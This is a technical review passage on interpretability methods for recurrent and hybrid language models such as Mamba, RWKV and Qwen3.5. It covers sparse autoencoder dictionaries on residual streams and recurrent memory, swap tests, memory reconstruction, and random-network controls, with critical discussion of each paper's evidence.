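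*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that single units of the vectors between a transformer's layers were no more interpretable than random directions, so an analyst loses little by not studying those units individually.

### Two places to look

In a recurrent language model, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which goes to the next layer for the same token. The layer's memory goes to the same layer for the next token.

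Paulo and colleagues changed the behaviour of Mamba and RWKV by altering either the residual stream or the recurrent state. For example, they took the difference between RWKV's state after "Use French" and after "Write in English", added it to the state once, just before the answer, and the model wrote a story about a dog in French. Changing both the residual stream and the state had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state. However, information stored in the state may be absent from the residual stream if the current token doesn't read it.

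Most work on recurrent models has used the residual stream, where the transformer methods apply unchanged. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 24,576 entries on each layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. For each Pythia entry, they found the Mamba entry whose activity correlated most with it over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between Pythia and a copy trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 between two sets of dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model. So most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 comes from the dictionaries themselves, and changing the architecture lowers the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed does. Single units in the two models hardly matched. The researchers found similar results for RWKV.

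The best matches were mostly simple entries that responded to one word or punctuation mark. Entries with more complex meanings usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.8, and those with almost no match were mostly uninterpretable.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report much stronger agreement, with 99.98% of Mamba's entries aligned with an entry in Pythia-70M. They measured agreement with the Jaccard score, the number of tokens on which both entries are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They counted a pair as aligned if it scored above 0.35, a threshold they based on the observed scores, which ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41. Even at 0.41, two entries that are each active on 100 tokens share only about 58 of them.

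Whether 0.35 is better than chance depends on how often the entries are active. Two unrelated entries score about 0.005 if each is active on 1% of tokens, but 0.33 if each is active on half of them. A search through 32,768 unrelated candidates would also favour the most frequently active one. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no chance distribution to compare with, so the 0.35 score adds little to the earlier comparison.

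### Entries shaped like the model's own writes

The memory itself needs a different kind of dictionary, because in many recent models it is a table. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model, uses Gated DeltaNet layers, a delta-rule design with 16 separate memories, or heads, per layer. Each memory is a table $S$ of 128 by 128 numbers. For every token, the model computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and two gates, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$:

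$$S_t = \alpha_t(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The forget gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the old table, the bracket erases some of what the table held under this key, and the last term writes the value under the key. This write is a rank-1 matrix because it is the outer product of the key and the value. For example, with $k=(1,0)$ and $v=(2,3)$, the write has 2 and 3 in its first row and zeros in its second. If a later token reads this table with the query (0.5, 1), it gets back (1, 1.5), which is the value scaled by 0.5, the dot product of the query and the key.

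*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) gives each dictionary entry the form of a single write to the table, a product of two vectors, which takes 256 numbers. An ordinary sparse autoencoder could treat the table as a vector of 16,384 numbers, but one entry might then mix many writes. Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 entries, with 32 active at a time, on the tables that Qwen3.5-0.8B produced while reading 5,000 web passages. In the main example, only 316 entries were ever active on held-out text. One responded to punctuation next to list numbers, and another to pieces of newly introduced names.

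To test an entry, Young picked a position where the dictionary was active, took the entry with the largest coefficient, and ran the rest of the model in three versions:

1. The entry, multiplied by its coefficient, replaces the model's write.
2. Nothing replaces the write.
3. A random rank-1 matrix with the same coefficient replaces the write.

The score is the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the undisturbed model, which is 0 if they are identical. The entry gave a lower divergence than no write at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, taken from one head in each of three layers. Mamba-2's update has a different form, so Young gave the entries that form, and they gave a lower divergence than no write at 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

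| Memory | Entry (median KL) | No write | Random matrix | Entry beats no write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

Comparing the entry with an empty write is a weak test. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the entry is still more than 70% of the divergence with no write, so the entry is a poor substitute for the write, though better than nothing. It may also do better partly because it resembles a typical write, not this token's write in particular. Substituting the average of the model's own writes would test that. The sizes in the table are less reliable than their order, because the paper also gives medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual entries in layer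 9, about a thousandth of the figure for the whole layer.

The dictionary entries didn't always need the special shape. Young also trained an ordinary dictionary on the flattened table and kept only the strongest rank-1 piece of each reconstruction. This did as well as the matched entries on Qwen3.5-0.8B (91.4% against 91.3%), but worse in an earlier run on Mamba-2 (76.3% against 82.9%).

The test failed on three other models. On the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the entry beat making no write at only 48% of positions, about chance, even though the model's dictionary reconstructed the memory more accurately than the smaller model's did. In DeltaNet, some entries pointed in almost the same direction as the model's writes, but they also beat making no write only 48% of the time. DeltaNet has no forget gate, so its table accumulates everything it has written. Young attributes the failure to the dictionary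 learning the average direction of this history, which reveals little about the latest write. On RWKV-7, the rate was 45%.

Young also derived a formula for how an entry changes the score of a possible next token:

$$\Delta\ell \approx G\,(w\cdot q)\,(v\cdot u)$$

Here $w$ is the half of the entry that the query $q$ must match, $v$ is the half that the query reads back, $u$ holds the output weights for the token, and $G$ is the share that survives the forget gates. The formula fitted the measured changes at one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B with a median $R^2$ of 0.98. However, according to an appendix, $G$ came from a least-squares fit for each prompt, entry and token, which makes the close fit less impressive. When Young used the formula to choose a direction that should promote a given token, the score moved the right way in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and measured sizes of the change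 had a correlation of only 0.16.

Writing such a direction into three successive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write, made tokens the model had ranked 100th to 1,000th appear in all 300 continuations, up from a third of them. The direction came from the output weights, not the dictionary, so this is evidence that a researcher can steer the model through its memory, but not that the dictionary's entries are meaningful. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2.

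### What Mamba's memory loses

Autoencoders that aren't sparse can also be useful here. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of a text the memory loses. The researchers ran a passage through a frozen Mamba model, then gave its final memory to a second copy of Mamba trained to reconstruct the passage. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for passages of 4 tokens and 66.6 for passages of 256.

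They measured a token's omission rate as 1 minus the ratio of its count in the reconstruction to its count in the original. In news text, this model omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of the words in organisations' names. A version with 1.4 billion parameters omitted 22.7% and 12.3%. Sequences of 256 random numbers were almost impossible to recover, with an overlap of 0.5. At 256 tokens, reconstructions of tweets in African American Vernacular English were 5.6 points worse than those of the same tweets in Standard American English.

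A correct reconstruction of a random number is strong evidence that the memory contained it. A failure is weaker evidence of forgetting because, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, the decoder may have failed to read what was there. The comparison between kinds of word is also hard to interpret, because a decoder trained on English can guess many instances of "the" without any memory but can't guess a telephone number. Consistent with this, omissions were more common in passages to which the model assigned lower probability. Running the decoder from an empty memory would show how much of the difference between kinds of word comes from guessing.

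*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* uses a sparse autoencoder for a rough summary of Mamba's activity. The autoencoder compresses 768 numbers into 230, so it does the opposite of separating superposed features. The paper finds its "bottleneck" by splitting the weights into sparsely used pieces and measuring how evenly each layer uses them. This measure peaked at layer 20 of 24 in the smallest Mamba and, according to the paper's slides, at 83% to 90% of the depth in all five Mamba sizes.

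The researchers then picked the subspaces of layer 20 whose activity varied most as the input changed, tested each by setting it to zero, and multiplied the useful ones by 2 or 5. Across seven models and six benchmarks, performance improved by 8.27% on average. But they had picked 668 of 768 subspaces, too many to form a narrow bottleneck. In a control on one instruction-following benchmark, amplifying the chosen subspaces left accuracy at the original 72.5%, while amplifying random subspaces lowered it to 67.0% and a separate high-variance selection to 33.5%. Elsewhere, the paper reports its largest gain on this benchmark, so the evidence that the chosen subspaces limit performance is mixed.

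### Is the remainder noise?

A dictionary never reconstructs the activity perfectly, but the error is probably not all noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted a linear regression to predict this error from the original activity in Gemma, a transformer. New dictionaries trained on the predictable part of the error had lower reconstruction loss and more interpretable entries than those trained on the rest. The predictable part therefore probably contains features for which the original dictionary had no entry. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this with its finding, also on Gemma, that dictionaries trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general ones, and that less of it was linearly predictable.

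The unpredictable part isn't necessarily noise either, since a code based on magnitude might end up there. Recurrent memory is another reason for caution, because the output can depend on as little as 4% of a unit's variance, as in the delay task. The failure on Qwen3.5-4B also shows that a smaller remainder doesn't make the entries better substitutes for the model's writes.

### Do two training runs find the same entries?

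Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 entries on the same activity in the transformer Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the entries were shared across seeds. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty.

The entries that do not reappear may still describe something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2, another transformer. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many entries reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few in an intermediate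 number.

The researchers then removed entries from the reconstruction and fed what was left back into GPT-2. Removing unstable entries did much less damage than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable entries to make up for their being active less often. The unstable entries mostly responded to surface patterns, such as fragments of words. But the subspace these entries spanned was similar from run to run. If several features share a plane, many pairs of axes describe that plane equally well, so the entries can differ between runs even though they describe the same activity.

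In recurrent memory, the agreement looks far worse. Young found that fewer than 1% of the entries from one seed had a match in another, although the number of entries of each type varied by only 4% to 12%. Part of the gap comes from a stricter threshold of 0.9. If Young compared whole matrices, the test was stricter still, because the cosine similarity between two rank-1 matrices is the product of the similarities between their halves. Two entries whose halves each matched at 0.9 would score 0.81 and fail. An individual entry named in one such dictionary will probably not appear in the next. The unmatched entries may still share a subspace, as in GPT-2, and the same analysis could test this.

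### Do entries look interpretable without training?

As with probes, dictionaries trained on a network have to be compared with dictionaries trained on a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each entry from examples, then used it to judge which marked words had really activated the entry. In many settings, entries from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Words have regular patterns before any network processes them, and a random network can preserve these patterns.

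Trained and random models did differ on one measure, the range of words each entry responded to. Entries in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, while entries from random models responded to only one or a few words. Researchers looking for evidence of learned structure should therefore look for entries that respond to the same idea in different words.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They fixed the encoder or the entries at random values, or kept the entries close to random values, and trained the rest on the transformers Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These restricted dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in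 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. Four kinds of dictionary each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Some tests that measure effects on the output are harder for a random dictionary to pass. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that pushing a transformer's activity along random directions had effects that nobody could explain, even in late layers, where the effects of learned entries were easier to explain.

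All of these random controls used transformers. Recurrent models probably need them just as much, since parts of speech can already be read from an untrained LSTM's state. The swap test in *WriteSAE* doesn't replace them, because an entry that resembles a write can beat an empty write whether or not training gave that write a function. The missing control is to train the same dictionary on a copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B with random weights and count how many entries still seem to track lists or names.
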